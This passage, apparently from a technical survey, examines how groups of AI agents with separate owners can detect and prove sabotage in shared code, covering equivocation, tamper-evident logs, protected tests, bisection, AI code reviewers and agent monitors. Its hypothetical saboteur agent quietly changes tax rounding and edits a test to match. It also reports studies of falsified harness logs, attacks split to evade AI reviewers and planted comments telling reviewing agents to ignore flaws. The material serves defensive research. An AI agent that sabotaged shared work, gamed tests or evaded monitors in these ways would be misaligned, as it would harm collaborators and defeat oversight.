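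But the agents labeled malicious were told to solve the problem, not to deceive anyone. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers had picked ten questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones tend to get wrong. Even so, 63% of the agents' answers were right before any discussion. With one honest agent and six malicious ones, that figure could have been at most 14% if the malicious agents had always been wrong, so most of them must often have answered correctly.

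Zheng and colleagues also developed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, agents report how confident they are. In another, a small program trained to predict whether an answer is right estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. The second version led the group to the right answer every time, even when only the one honest agent started with it. But in a workspace shared by several owners, agents usually can't inspect each other's internal activity, and a liar can claim to be confident.

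Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this weakness with dishonest agents that gave wrong answers and claimed total confidence. In their alternative method, an agent ignores such claims and does the following in each of six rounds:

1. It scores its own answer and every answer it receives.
2. Among the answers it scored below its own, it discards the worst, up to a set number.
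3. It revises its own answer in the light of the rest.

In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol and three dishonest ones worked on competition mathematics. When the agents trusted claims of confidence, a majority of the honest agents reached the right answer on 10% of the problems. When they scored the answers themselves, the figure was 93.3%.

However, the honest agents had solved every problem correctly before they exchanged any answers, so they would have done even better by ignoring the others. Exchanging answers did help in a test with smaller models and one dishonest agent among seven, where the weaker honest agents improved from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%. Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, in groups of seven or nine agents without tools. They also note that an overconfident agent may discard the right answers and keep its own wrong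 one.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a leaderless scheme that divides agents into workers, which answer, and evaluators, which score the answers. Many earlier schemes appoint a leader whose answer the others accept or reject, so a series of dishonest leaders can hold up the group. In DecentLLMs, all workers answer at once. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logic, and the answer with the highest combined score wins.

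The scheme combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single score per evaluator, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 85 and 90 and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average drops from 85 to 51, but the median drops only from 85 to 80. Dishonest evaluators can't move the median far as long as they are a minority.

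The scheme answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Simulated schemes with a leader answered 64 correctly when two-thirds of the agents had to accept the leader's answer, and 50 when a simple majority was enough. The simulations assumed that the leader proposed a mediocre answer that could barely win the vote, so real leaders might do better.

On one question, Jo also added dishonest evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The scheme chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but with seven it chose a dishonest worker's answer. The dishonest workers were easy to recognise because they put advertisements in their answers and changed numbers at random. Honest evaluators still ranked a wrong answer from an honest worker above some correct ones, an error that protecting the vote from dishonest evaluators doesn't fix.

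### Why the one-third bound still holds

None of these results contradicts the theorem, which states that if messages are unsigned or may be late, no method can guarantee agreement against every possible strategy once liars make up a third of the group. Another strategy might still defeat a group that copes with weak models or with liars who push for extreme numbers. Jo's scheme also makes different assumptions. Its agents sign their messages, the delays have a known limit, and most evaluators are honest, so the one-third bound doesn't apply.

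The mathematics tests also posed a different problem from the story of the generals. In the story, a lieutenant can learn what the commander told another lieutenant only from those two, and can't work it out by reasoning. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem doesn't have to rely on other agents for the answer, so it can be right even if the other six are lying. Berdoz and colleagues' game had no correct number to work out, and agents found it hard even when they were all honest.

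Both kinds of question come up in the billing program. B can work out the tax on a 99-cent item from the written requirement, and the answer is 20 cents even if A, C and D all say 19. But if B has just joined with a fresh copy and no signed log, it can't work out whether A's check was on the shared branch yesterday. It has to ask the others, so whether it gets the right answer depends on how many of them lie.

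## Which kinds of misconduct can agents prove to one another?

With signatures and hashes, agents can prove that one of them told different agents different things, altered a log whose hash they already held, or made a change that the rules forbid. These methods can't prove that an edit is bad if its author had permission to make it, signed it and showed everyone the same version. Some older systems reran a suspect's program to check whether it had behaved correctly, but this works poorly for language models, which can respond differently to the same input.

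### Two edits with the same number

A majority vote can protect a group from a liar without identifying the liar. To expose the liar, the agents need evidence that will convince those who didn't witness the lie. Telling different agents conflicting things (equivocation) often leaves such evidence.

Suppose the four agents in the billing program have no server and send their edits to each other directly. Each agent numbers its edits, and D has made six so far. D now makes two different edits, numbers them both 7, and sends one to B and the other to C. With invented hashes, they look like this:

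| | Sent to B | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|
| Number | D's edit 7 | D's edit 7 |
| Content | Corrects a spelling mistake | Rounds tax down |
| Hash of the edit it builds on | a41c (D's edit 6) | a41c (D's edit 6) |
| Its own hash | 3f90 | d27b |
| Signature | D's | D's |

Agent D can sign two different edits with the same number and send one to B and the other to C. To save time, B and C compare only the highest edit number they have received from each agent. Both have D's edits up to 7, so they wrongly conclude that they have the same edits. Kleppmann (2022) describes this attack in *Making CRDTs Byzantine Fault Tolerant* and points out that signing the edits doesn't prevent it. Both signatures are genuine, and nobody has compared the two edits.

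If B and C compare the hashes of their newest edits instead, they notice the mismatch and send each other what is missing. Each then holds two edits signed by D, neither of which builds on the other. An honest agent always builds on its own previous edit, so its edits form a single line, but D's edits have split into two branches. A can check this evidence with D's public key, without trusting B or C.

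B and C have to be able to reach each other without going through D, or D can stop them from comparing the two versions. If D never sends edit 7 to C, C can still get it from B, but they can't prove much, because D's message to C might have been lost on the way.

### Keeping both edits

Kleppmann's aim was to keep the honest agents' copies identical in spite of such behaviour. CRDTs, which merge edits in any order, normally assume that every participant follows the rules. Kleppmann adapts them as follows:

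1. Each edit's hash serves as its name, so two different edits can't have the same one.
2. Each edit lists the hashes of the edits it directly builds on. The result resembles a Git history without merge commits, because an edit made after two others can simply list both.
3. When two agents synchronise, they exchange the hashes of their newest edits. If these match, so does everything before them. If not, the agents work backwards through the history and send each other whatever is missing.
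4. An agent holds back an edit until it has all the edits that the new one builds on. If D names an edit that doesn't exist, the honest agents never apply D's edit.
5. An agent decides whether an edit is valid by looking only at that edit and its ancestors, the earlier edits that it builds on directly or indirectly.

The last step prevents a subtler disagreement. Suppose C adds a line to the invoice, and D sends an edit that deletes this line but doesn't list C's edit as an ancestor. A already has C's line and could apply the deletion, but B hasn't received the line yet and couldn't. Under Kleppmann's rule, both reject D's edit, so their copies will match once B receives C's line.

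This works with any number of dishonest agents, as long as the honest ones can reach each other directly or through other honest agents. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, had already proved that honest agents end up with the same set of edits. Kleppmann conjectured, but did not prove, that the whole method is enough to make CRDTs in general converge.

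The one-third bound doesn't apply because the agents keep both edits and don't decide which came first. Accepting only one edit as D's seventh would require a vote with a large enough honest majority. Without a vote, D's user gains no power over the outcome by running a hundred extra agents.

### What merging can't protect

A group that never agrees on the order of its edits can't enforce every rule. Kleppmann and Howard define Byzantine eventual consistency, which requires that honest copies never break the application's declared rules, eventually apply the same edits, and reach the same state. They prove that a group with any number of dishonest members can achieve this only if edits that each follow the rules on their own still follow them when merged.

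Suppose invoice numbers must be unique, and A and B each issue an invoice numbered 1042 at the same time. Each copy is fine on its own, but the merged copy has two invoices with that number. Or suppose a customer has $100 of credit, which must not fall below zero. If A and B each deduct $80, the merged balance is −$60. Additions to the balance don't cause this problem.

In the proof, A and B are honest, everyone else is dishonest, and messages between A and B are very slow. Neither can wait forever for the other, and the dishonest agents don't relay their messages. Both therefore go ahead, and the conflict appears when their messages arrive. Kleppmann and Howard suggest using a vote only for the operations that need one. In an auction, for example, agents could submit bids without agreeing on their order and vote only to settle the winner.

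Merging can also break the rule that the program must compile. Two edits can each compile separately but not together, like the incompatible functions in the CRDT workspace *AgentRoom*, leaving every agent with an identical copy of a broken program. *AgentRoom* cites a 5–10% rate of semantic conflicts in CodeCRDT, an earlier system in which agents inferred each other's plans from the shared text.

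AgentRoom lets agents claim whole files before writing, and its main experiments had no file conflicts. But in another run, the agents defined the same four lists of named values in two files, with slight differences. Neither file claims nor a CRDT can prevent this duplication. No agent lied or broke the protocol in these cases, so there is no misconduct to prove.

### Shutting out an equivocator

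Kleppmann's method lets D keep equivocating forever. The honest copies stay identical, but D can fill them with conflicting edits. *The Blocklace* (Almeida and Shapiro, 2024) therefore proposes a similar graph in which each edit's name is its hash, signed by its author. If an author signs two edits and neither builds on the other, the two edits prove that the author equivocated.

Excluding D is harder than proving its guilt. The agents can't simply discard the second of D's two edits, because B and C received them in a different order and would discard different ones. In the blocklace, both edits stay in the graph as evidence, and the honest agents do the following:

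- Once A has the evidence, it stops accepting new edits from D.
- A's own next edit builds on everything A has accepted, including the evidence, so others can see that A knows about D.
- A also holds back new edits from C until one of them shows that C has the evidence too.

The last step deals with accomplices. If C is working with D, C can keep building on D's new edits and pretend that the evidence never arrived. Nobody can prove that C is lying, because messages may be arbitrarily late. But A doesn't need proof, because it can hold back C's edits until C acknowledges what D did. A accepts them sooner if an honest agent has already built on them. Almeida and Shapiro prove that honest agents eventually stop accepting edits from D, so D can harm only a finite part of the history.

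That part may still be long, and excluding D doesn't undo it. Both conflicting edits count as shared content because neither has the evidence of equivocation among its ancestors. If one of them rounds tax down, the program keeps rounding tax down until another agent corrects it.

The method would also need adjusting for AI agents. The proof assumes that every honest agent keeps producing edits forever, but a coding agent usually stops when it finishes its task. If C stops before it acknowledges the evidence against D, A may never accept C's last honest edits. And if D restarts from an old copy and continues under the same key, it can accidentally split its line of edits. This would leave the same evidence as a deliberate lie, so agents should save their latest edit somewhere safe before they sign another.

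### Checking everything an agent did

Equivocation is only one way to break a protocol. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that can detect any departure from a known program, as long as the departure affects an honest participant. Suppose D has 10 gigabytes of storage to lend. It grants 8 to A and, before A has returned them, grants 5 to C. Each grant looks proper to the agent that receives it, but together they total 13 gigabytes, which is more than D has.

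PeerReview would expose D as follows:

1. D keeps a log of every message it sends or receives, with the entries linked in a hash chain.
2. D attaches to each message a signed hash of its newest log entry, and the recipient returns one for its own log. D can't later deny having sent the message, and it can't invent one that it never received.
3. A and C pass D's signed hashes on to D's witnesses, which are other agents with the job of checking D. If D kept one log to show A and another to show C, no single chain can contain both hashes, and that is proof of misconduct.
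4. The witnesses run their own copy of the program that D is supposed to be running, feed it the inputs in D's log and compare the outputs. The correct program would not have granted C the 5 gigabytes, so the log itself proves that D misbehaved.
5. If D refuses to hand over its log, the witnesses can only suspect it. D can clear itself at any time by answering, and until then the others can refuse to deal with it.

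Haeberlen and colleagues give two guarantees. First, if a fault affects an honest participant, every honest participant will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty participant, though this may be an accomplice that passed on the fault's effects. Second, an honest participant can always clear itself of suspicion. Others may suspect it for a while if it is slow to reply, but they can never produce proof against it.

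PeerReview's guarantees require that messages between honest participants eventually arrive, that each participant has a fixed identity and a key nobody else can use, and that the witnesses have a copy of the correct program. The program must be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Every dishonest participant also needs at least one honest witness. If a dishonest participant has none, PeerReview can miss its faults, but it still won't identify an honest participant as faulty. One honest witness out of ten is enough because others can check the evidence it presents, so it doesn't need a majority to agree with it.

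PeerReview's checks add a lot of computation and network traffic. When file servers had two witnesses each, their capacity fell to about a third, because each server had to repeat the work of two others as well as doing its own. In an email system, five witnesses per computer raised network traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. But when three computers in that system colluded to deny that a stored item existed, PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers.

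### Why replay can't show that a model's edit is wrong

Language models usually don't meet the condition that programs be deterministic. If B gives D's model the same instructions and files, and the model now rounds tax to the nearest cent, B hasn't proved that D misbehaved, because the model may really have produced a different answer the first time.

Ordinary programs also use random numbers and clocks. Haeberlen and colleagues record the starting value of the random-number generator and the time of each event so that a witness can reproduce them. Du and Chen (2026) describe *Audita*, a system for assigning responsibility when groups of AI agents and robots cause harm. They explain that to reproduce a language model's output, a witness would need the model's weights (its internal numbers), identical versions of all tools, and a server running nothing else. Running several requests together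 can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the rounding and possibly the answer. For models that only their developer can run, Du and Chen accept repeated runs and a statistical estimate in place of exact reproduction.

Other proposals for recording what agents do therefore offer weaker guarantees. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a guarantee that nobody can later deny what an agent logged, but does not require that anyone be able to reproduce it. *NovaFabric* (2026) likewise distinguishes between reconstructing a run from sealed records and calling the live model again, which may produce a different run.

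The main problem is that PeerReview needs a reference program whose behaviour is correct by definition, and a language model can't be one even if its runs can be replayed exactly. If D's user told it to corrupt the tax calculation, an exact replay would corrupt it again. D's log would pass, because the replay confirms only that D ran the model and instructions recorded in the log.

Agents can still replay everything around the model by treating its replies as recorded inputs, like the time of day. If D reports that all tests passed on a certain commit, B can run the same tests on that commit. If the tests are deterministic, a failure proves D's signed report false. But nobody checks the model's reply, in which D chose to round down, because it is now an input. Haeberlen and colleagues compare such inputs to the readings of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's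 own log isn't enough to find the error, so someone has to compare its readings with another station's.

### Logs that were false from the start

A hash chain can't show that the entries in a log were true when D wrote them. For AI agents, the log's writer is usually the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

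Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then added a second record, written outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records let them detect 64 of 66 altered records without flagging any of the 84 unaltered ones. AI models that read only the harness's record did much worse. The two more cautious models detected about half the alterations, while a third detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

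PeerReview has two records of every message between agents, because both the sender and the recipient log it. It has no second record of what D does on its own machine. If D's user controls that machine, someone else has to keep the second record. The company that supplies the model could keep it, since it sees every request. In a test by Dai and colleagues, the supplier's stored copies matched their outside record exactly.

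A proven gap in a log can have an innocent cause. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool request at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 records in one set of runs lacked requests the model had made, although nobody had tampered with anything.

### Forbidden changes and permitted harm

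In many shared workspaces, the rules allow any change. *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Environments* (Jacob, Bayreuther and Hartenstein, 2021) notes that CRDT users can normally make any update, so "deleting is not a Byzantine act". D is therefore following the protocol when it removes A's check in case 1.

To prove that one of them made a forbidden change, the agents need a rule and a way to tell who broke it. Jacob and colleagues point out that some CRDTs send only the resulting content, so no one can prove who changed what. CRDTs that send individual edits can require a signature on each one. The agents can then check the signer against a list of permissions, much as gittuf does for Git. They can also block forbidden actions before they run. In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues found that checking each action beforehand and recording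 it in a tamper-evident log added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

AgentRoom shows why a rule without signatures is hard to enforce. Nothing stops its agents from changing files they haven't claimed. In 26 of 65 runs, at least one changed file had never been claimed. The saved records don't include which agent made each change, so it's impossible to tell from them how often one agent edited a file that another had claimed.

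Breaking the rule wasn't necessarily harmful either. Runs with unclaimed changes had a higher average quality score than the rest (0.67 out of 1, against 0.58). In one run, an agent fixed one line in another agent's file because the error was blocking all the tests, then apologised. An agent that proves another broke the rule therefore still has to find out whether the change did any damage.

Case 2 is the reverse, because D does damage without breaking a rule. It changes the rounding and B's test, signs both edits, sends everyone the same version and keeps an accurate log. Du and Chen state that harmful content signed with a valid key passes all the checks on the record. The record correctly names D as the author of both edits, and the other agents know what D did, but the signatures and hashes don't show that it was wrong.

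They can make some of this harm provable by writing more precise rules beforehand. If only B may edit the tax tests, anyone can verify that D broke the rules by changing the test. If the rules also state that tax on a 99-cent item at 20% must be 20 cents, anyone can run D's version and see that it gives 19.

The rules should concern each agent's own conduct, because a dishonest agent can make an innocent one part of the cause. Suppose D corrupts the rounding whenever A has committed something that day, and cites A's commit as its reason. The damage would not have happened without A's commit, so a search for causes would implicate A. Du and Chen therefore hold an agent culpable only if it broke a rule recorded in advance and the breach contributed to the harm. A is not culpable by this standard because it broke no rule, but neither is D if no recorded rule covered rounding.

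## How can agents find corruption that leaves the work looking normal?

Agents can find this kind of corruption by running the work and checking the result against something the saboteur couldn't change, such as a protected test, a general rule, an independent calculation or an older version. Once they know what is broken, they can usually find the commit that broke it with a few more tests. AI reviewers, which mostly read code rather than run it, catch many planted flaws but miss many others, especially when the description of a change gives a plausible reason for it. Other detectors monitor the agents instead of the files, but they need access that the agents' different owners may not give.

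### Tests that the saboteur can't edit

In case 2, D makes the program round tax down and edits B's test to expect 19 cents instead of 20, so every test passes. The simplest defence is for B to keep its own copy of the test where D can't write to it, and to run it on each new version. That copy still expects 20 cents, so it fails as soon as B runs it on the version that returns 19.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation to compare AI agents that do machine-learning research. Each agent gets a list of the files it may edit. A separate program makes the edits, runs the experiments and shows the agent only its scores on one set of data. When the agent has used up its attempts, the program runs the agent's best version once on a second set that the agent has never seen. Zou and colleagues designed this to make the comparison fair, but it would also stop D from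 rewriting a test or fitting the code to it.

Making the test read-only isn't enough. If D can read it, D can pass it by making the program charge 20 cents on a 99-cent item and round down for every other price. B can prevent this by keeping some examples private, but then honest agents can't run those examples before they commit.

A protected test also covers only what its author thought of. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten real software projects, and all of them pass the project's relevant tests. Protected tests can also go out of date. If the rounding requirement changes for a good reason, B's test will fail until B updates it, and B may have finished its task long ago.

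### Rules that hold for any input

An invariant is a rule that must hold whatever the input. One invariant for the billing program is that the tax charged is always within half a cent of the exact tax. An agent can check this rule on randomly generated prices, so nobody has to write out the expected answers. On a 99-cent item, D's version charges 0.8 cents less than the exact tax, which breaks the rule.

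Testing a few random prices is enough to expose D. At a 20% rate, the exact tax on a price in whole cents ends in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. Rounding down gives the wrong amount only for the last two, so two prices in five reveal the fault. The chance that none of ten random prices reveals it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

A careful saboteur would make the fault rarer. If D's version rounds down for only one price in a million, even a test of 10,000 random prices has about a 1% chance of including that price.

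The agents also need the right invariants. Checking that tax is never negative, or that each invoice total equals the prices plus the tax, wouldn't catch D's change, because both are still true after it. Good invariants are easy to write for arithmetic but much harder for a report or a screen layout. Like tests, they need to be stored where D can't edit them.

### Recomputing the result

B can also write its own tax calculation from the written requirement, without looking at D's code, and compare the two results for a range of prices. Wherever they differ, at least one is wrong. This works even when no simple rule describes the results.

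The method assumes that the requirement is genuine and clear. If the requirement were only "round the tax", B and D could disagree without either being at fault. The method also assumes that the two calculations don't share a mistake, which is doubtful if B and D are copies of the same model.

A scientific paper should match the code its authors ran. *SciCoQA* (2026) is a benchmark that has language models list the discrepancies between a paper and its code, then repeats the test with the code alone to measure how much the paper helped. *Dude* (2026) found another weakness, which is that a single model tends to check in only one direction, taking a claim from the paper and searching the code for a match. It can then overlook code that does something the paper never mentions.

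B could make the same mistake. If it started only from the requirement, it would check the rounding but might not notice that D had also added a discount for one customer. B therefore also needs to go through the code and ask which requirement each part serves. Neither check is conclusive because, as *Dude* points out, a short description often allows several valid implementations, and not every detail of the code needs documenting.

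### Comparing the old version with the new one

Even without a written requirement, an agent can look for suspicious changes by running the versions from before and after D's commit on the same inputs. D's version charges one cent less tax on 40 of the prices from 1 to 100 cents and the same tax on the rest. If D described the edit as tidying up in the commit message, B has good reason to ask about the difference.

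This check assumes the old version was right. It also produces many false alarms, because bug fixes and new features are supposed to change what a program does. Someone still has to decide which differences are intended.

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, reduce the false alarms by looking for only one kind of difference. Their tool, LILY, searches for backdoors, which are hidden functions that give an attacker access in response to a secret input. It works as follows:

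1. A program called a fuzzer makes many inputs for the new version by altering earlier ones, and keeps those that reach new parts of the code.
2. For each input it keeps, LILY records the types of system call the new version makes. A system call is a request to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program.
3. LILY compares this set of calls with the sets that the new version makes on inputs saved from earlier checks. If it matches one of them, LILY treats the input as safe.
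4. If nothing matches, LILY runs the input on the old version. If the old version makes the same calls, the edit isn't responsible. Otherwise LILY raises an alarm and points to the changed lines involved.

One test used a release of the file-transfer program vsFTPd that attackers had tampered with. Any username containing ":)" gave them remote control of the machine. LILY narrowed 1,407 lines of changes to seven.

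Kokkonis and colleagues planted a backdoor in one commit for each of 13 programs and ran LILY for ten minutes at a time. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs on 432 harmless commits. For whole releases, which combine many changes, it caught 83% and raised false alarms in 4.3% of runs. They also replayed the 2021 attack on PHP, in which the attackers added a backdoor, reverted it and then restored it. LILY detected each insertion in 80% of runs.

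But LILY would miss D's rounding change, because charging 19 cents instead of 20 requires no unusual system call. It also checks only the code that the fuzzer reaches, which averaged about 32% of the lines in a sample of commits that changed code. And if a backdoor was already in the old version, both versions behave alike and LILY does not flag it.

An attacker can also get suspicious inputs into the saved collection beforehand, so that the backdoor later looks normal. Kokkonis and colleagues found that 100 such inputs lowered the detection rate. A stricter mode removed them, but it may also discard legitimate examples and so cause more false alarms.

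### Finding the commit that broke it

Suppose C discovers today that the program charges too little tax, and knows that it was right 1,000 commits ago. C can find the commit that introduced the fault by bisection, repeatedly testing the commit halfway through the remaining range. If that commit charges the correct 20 cents on a 99-cent item, the fault came later, and if it charges 19, the fault was already there. Each test halves the number of candidates, so about ten tests are enough (2^10 is 1,024). Git's bisect command automates the search.

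C has to use one fixed test kept outside the repository. If C ran the version of B's test stored with each commit, every commit would pass, because D changed the test along with the calculation.

Bisection also assumes that the behaviour broke once and stayed broken. Suppose D broke the rounding at commit 300, restored it at 400 and broke it again at 900. Commit 500 works, so C searches only the later half and finds the break at 900, but never learns about the invoices that were wrong between 300 and 400. Testing every tenth commit would reveal any break that lasted at least ten commits, but would take 100 tests instead of ten.

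The test also has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If a test is wrong 5% of the time, there is only about a 60% chance that ten results in a row are right. C can reduce this risk by running the test several times on each commit.

Even a correct bisection finds only the commit at which the fault appeared. If D added a faulty rounding function that nothing used, and C later connected it to the invoices, bisection would lead to C's commit. Wang and colleagues divided each of their attacks into two to eight parts, all of which were necessary. They checked this by leaving out each part and confirming that the attack failed while the program still worked. Agents can use the same method to look for other commits that contributed to a fault.

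Git's blame command is quicker but less reliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used it in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* to trace known bugs to the changes that introduced them. They had an AI model check the results, because an edit that merely reorganises the code can look like the source of a bug. Only 736 of the 1,168 links between bugs and changes passed.

### How well AI reviewers find flaws

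Many projects already have AI models review changes before merging them. Yang and colleagues tested such reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that humans later confirmed. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most important comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. On two large private codebases, where judging a change more often requires knowledge of the project, detection fell by as much as 25.5 percentage points.

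Across the six strongest models, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. The reviewers mostly read and searched, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. In another, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and judged the rest of the file against it.

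Those bugs were accidents, whereas the attacks in *PRWeaver* are deliberate. Each one enables something harmful, such as abusing gift cards, and Wang and colleagues ran an exploit to prove that it works. They tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on four ways of submitting the same attack:

| How the attack arrives | Attacks detected, weakest to strongest reviewer |
|---|---|
| In one pull request | 42% to 79% |
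| Split over several pull requests | 47% to 79% |
| Split, with 16 harmless pull requests in between | 34% to 66% |
| Split, with each part inside a genuine change and a description that covers both | 29% to 69% |

Mixing an attack with legitimate work helped the attacker, but splitting the attack up didn't, perhaps because splitting gave the reviewers several chances to notice something. Detection fell most when three of the reviewers had to examine an attack and 24 harmless pull requests together. They detected 16% to 22% of the attacks, compared with 50% to 60% when they reviewed the pull requests one at a time. Agents that check each other's work should therefore review every change separately, and form a view of the code before reading the author's explanation.

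In one attack, two edits together let a stolen login cookie keep working after the owner changed the password. The reviewer described both edits correctly but mistook them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. B could make the same mistake in case 2 by noticing that D rounds down and assuming somebody had asked for it.

Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or older models, the strongest being Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models probably do better. These percentages are likely to be out of date soon, given how quickly results improved in Yang and colleagues' tests.

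Attackers can also hide flaws in compiled programs, where there is no readable source code to review. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* gives models programs of about 40 megabytes and tools to analyze them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors. The benchmark also includes clean programs to measure false alarms.

A saboteur can also target the reviewer. *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a comment or other text in the code could instruct a reviewing agent to ignore a flaw, and that no defence fully solves this problem.

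### Reviewers that see flaws where there are none

Neither Yang's nor Wang's benchmark measures how often reviewers raise alarms about harmless changes. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and only one had to match the known bug. The others may have been useful, trivial or wrong. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of reviews that run over several rounds of revision, reports high rates of both false alarms and missed defects.

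Asking more agents doesn't necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to argue against the finding. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that a reviewer may rightly block a change but misidentify the problem, partly because the decisive evidence can be in code that the change didn't touch. In its proposed method, a reviewer first states a specific suspected flaw, then checks the key assumptions against the rest of the project. Applying this method to past changes in real projects uncovered twelve previously unknown vulnerabilities, each confirmed with a working demonstration.

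An agent that suspects the billing program rounds tax incorrectly should choose a specific price, predict the incorrect tax the program will calculate for it, and run the program, so that other agents can repeat the test.

### Detectors that watch the agents

Some detection methods examine the agents' behaviour instead of their files. One is to give a model staged tasks and read the records of what it did. When Anthropic tried this, its automated auditing agent identified only one of three saboteur models. A human caught the other two by reading the records with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

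Other detectors read the messages that agents send each other. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) proposes dedicated agents that monitor a shared conversation and report to a coordinator, which can isolate a suspect. Gosmar and Dahl tested one on 500 synthetic attacks and 500 harmless messages. Using the small model Gemma 4 12B, it caught 83.8% of the attacks, including all those rated easy but only 69% of those rated hard. It also flagged 11.4% of the harmless messages. Harmless messages would far outnumber attacks in a real workspace, so many of its alerts would be false.

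Fixed rules that searched for suspicious phrases caught nothing this model had missed, and adding them raised the false-positive rate to 16.8%. A separate check for suspicious patterns over several messages flagged all 25 conversations in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

The detector did worst on false or unsupported statements, catching 68 out of 100. That attack type is the one most like D telling the others that the requirement has changed. And if D edits the rounding without sending anyone a message, the detector has nothing to read.

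Some detectors also use the pattern of who talks to whom. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) represents agents as points in a graph and their messages as links. A trained program uses the text and the links to sort agents into attackers, agents that an attacker has misled, and unaffected agents. If D persuades C that tax should be rounded down and C repeats this to B, C spreads the error without being a saboteur. INFA-GUARD replaces suspected attackers but keeps the agents they misled and corrects their replies.

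INFA-GUARD also relies on what Zhou and colleagues call a "guilt-by-association principle", which holds that a misled agent has probably been in contact with an attacker or another misled agent. In one test, attackers tried to spread wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They succeeded 59.3% of the time without a defence and 23.3% with INFA-GUARD.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds each agent's memory and tool outputs to the graph to trace errors back to their source. In a similar test with agents arranged in a chain, attackers succeeded 52% of the time without a defence, 29.7% with INFA-GUARD and 16% with PropGuard. These figures measure detection and repair together, so they don't show how often either system accuses an honest agent.

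AcMAS, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) present in *When Agents Go Rogue*, doesn't depend on messages. It reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while producing an answer:

1. AcMAS records the activations from the model's final layer during runs known to be normal, scales each record to the same length, and averages them.
2. When an agent gives a new response, AcMAS measures the angle between its activations and this average. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle, so it is 0 if both point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
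3. If the score exceeds a threshold chosen in earlier tests, AcMAS flags the agent.

Xu and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed attackers and false accusations. AcMAS scored 0.94 when agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when each worked at its own pace, which is closer to how a shared workspace runs. The detectors based on message graphs scored 0.72 and 0.38 in the same two settings. In these tests, though, an outsider had corrupted the attacking agents, for example by planting instructions. The tests did not cover agents whose own users had ordered the sabotage.

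### Why the group may lack the access

All these detectors need information that agents with separate owners may not be able to collect:

| Detector | What it must be able to see | Why the group may not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Agents | Every message between agents | Agents may talk privately or coordinate only through files |
| INFA-GUARD | Every message, its sender and its recipient | If influence passes through files, the links depend on who read what, which Git doesn't record |
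| PropGuard | The same, plus each agent's memory and tool output | These are usually on a machine that the agent's owner controls |
| AcMAS | The activations of each agent's model, and normal runs of the same model | Users of a commercial model usually can't read its activations, and an owner who can may refuse to share them |

An owner can also supply false information. If D's user ordered the sabotage, the user could submit activations from a harmless run. The others would need a way to verify that the activations came from the run that produced D's edit.

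The systems also need authority to act on what they find. Gosmar and Dahl's coordinator can revoke an agent's access, INFA-GUARD replaces agents, Yan and colleagues' system reruns parts of the agents' work, and Xu and colleagues' system adjusts a suspect agent's activations while it runs. In a group of equals, someone would have to give one agent these powers, and that agent could be D.

Each agent could instead run its own detector on the messages it receives. No agent would need special access, but each would see only part of the conversation and could miss equivocation unless the agents compared their messages.

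## Do current AI agents notice when others spoil their work?

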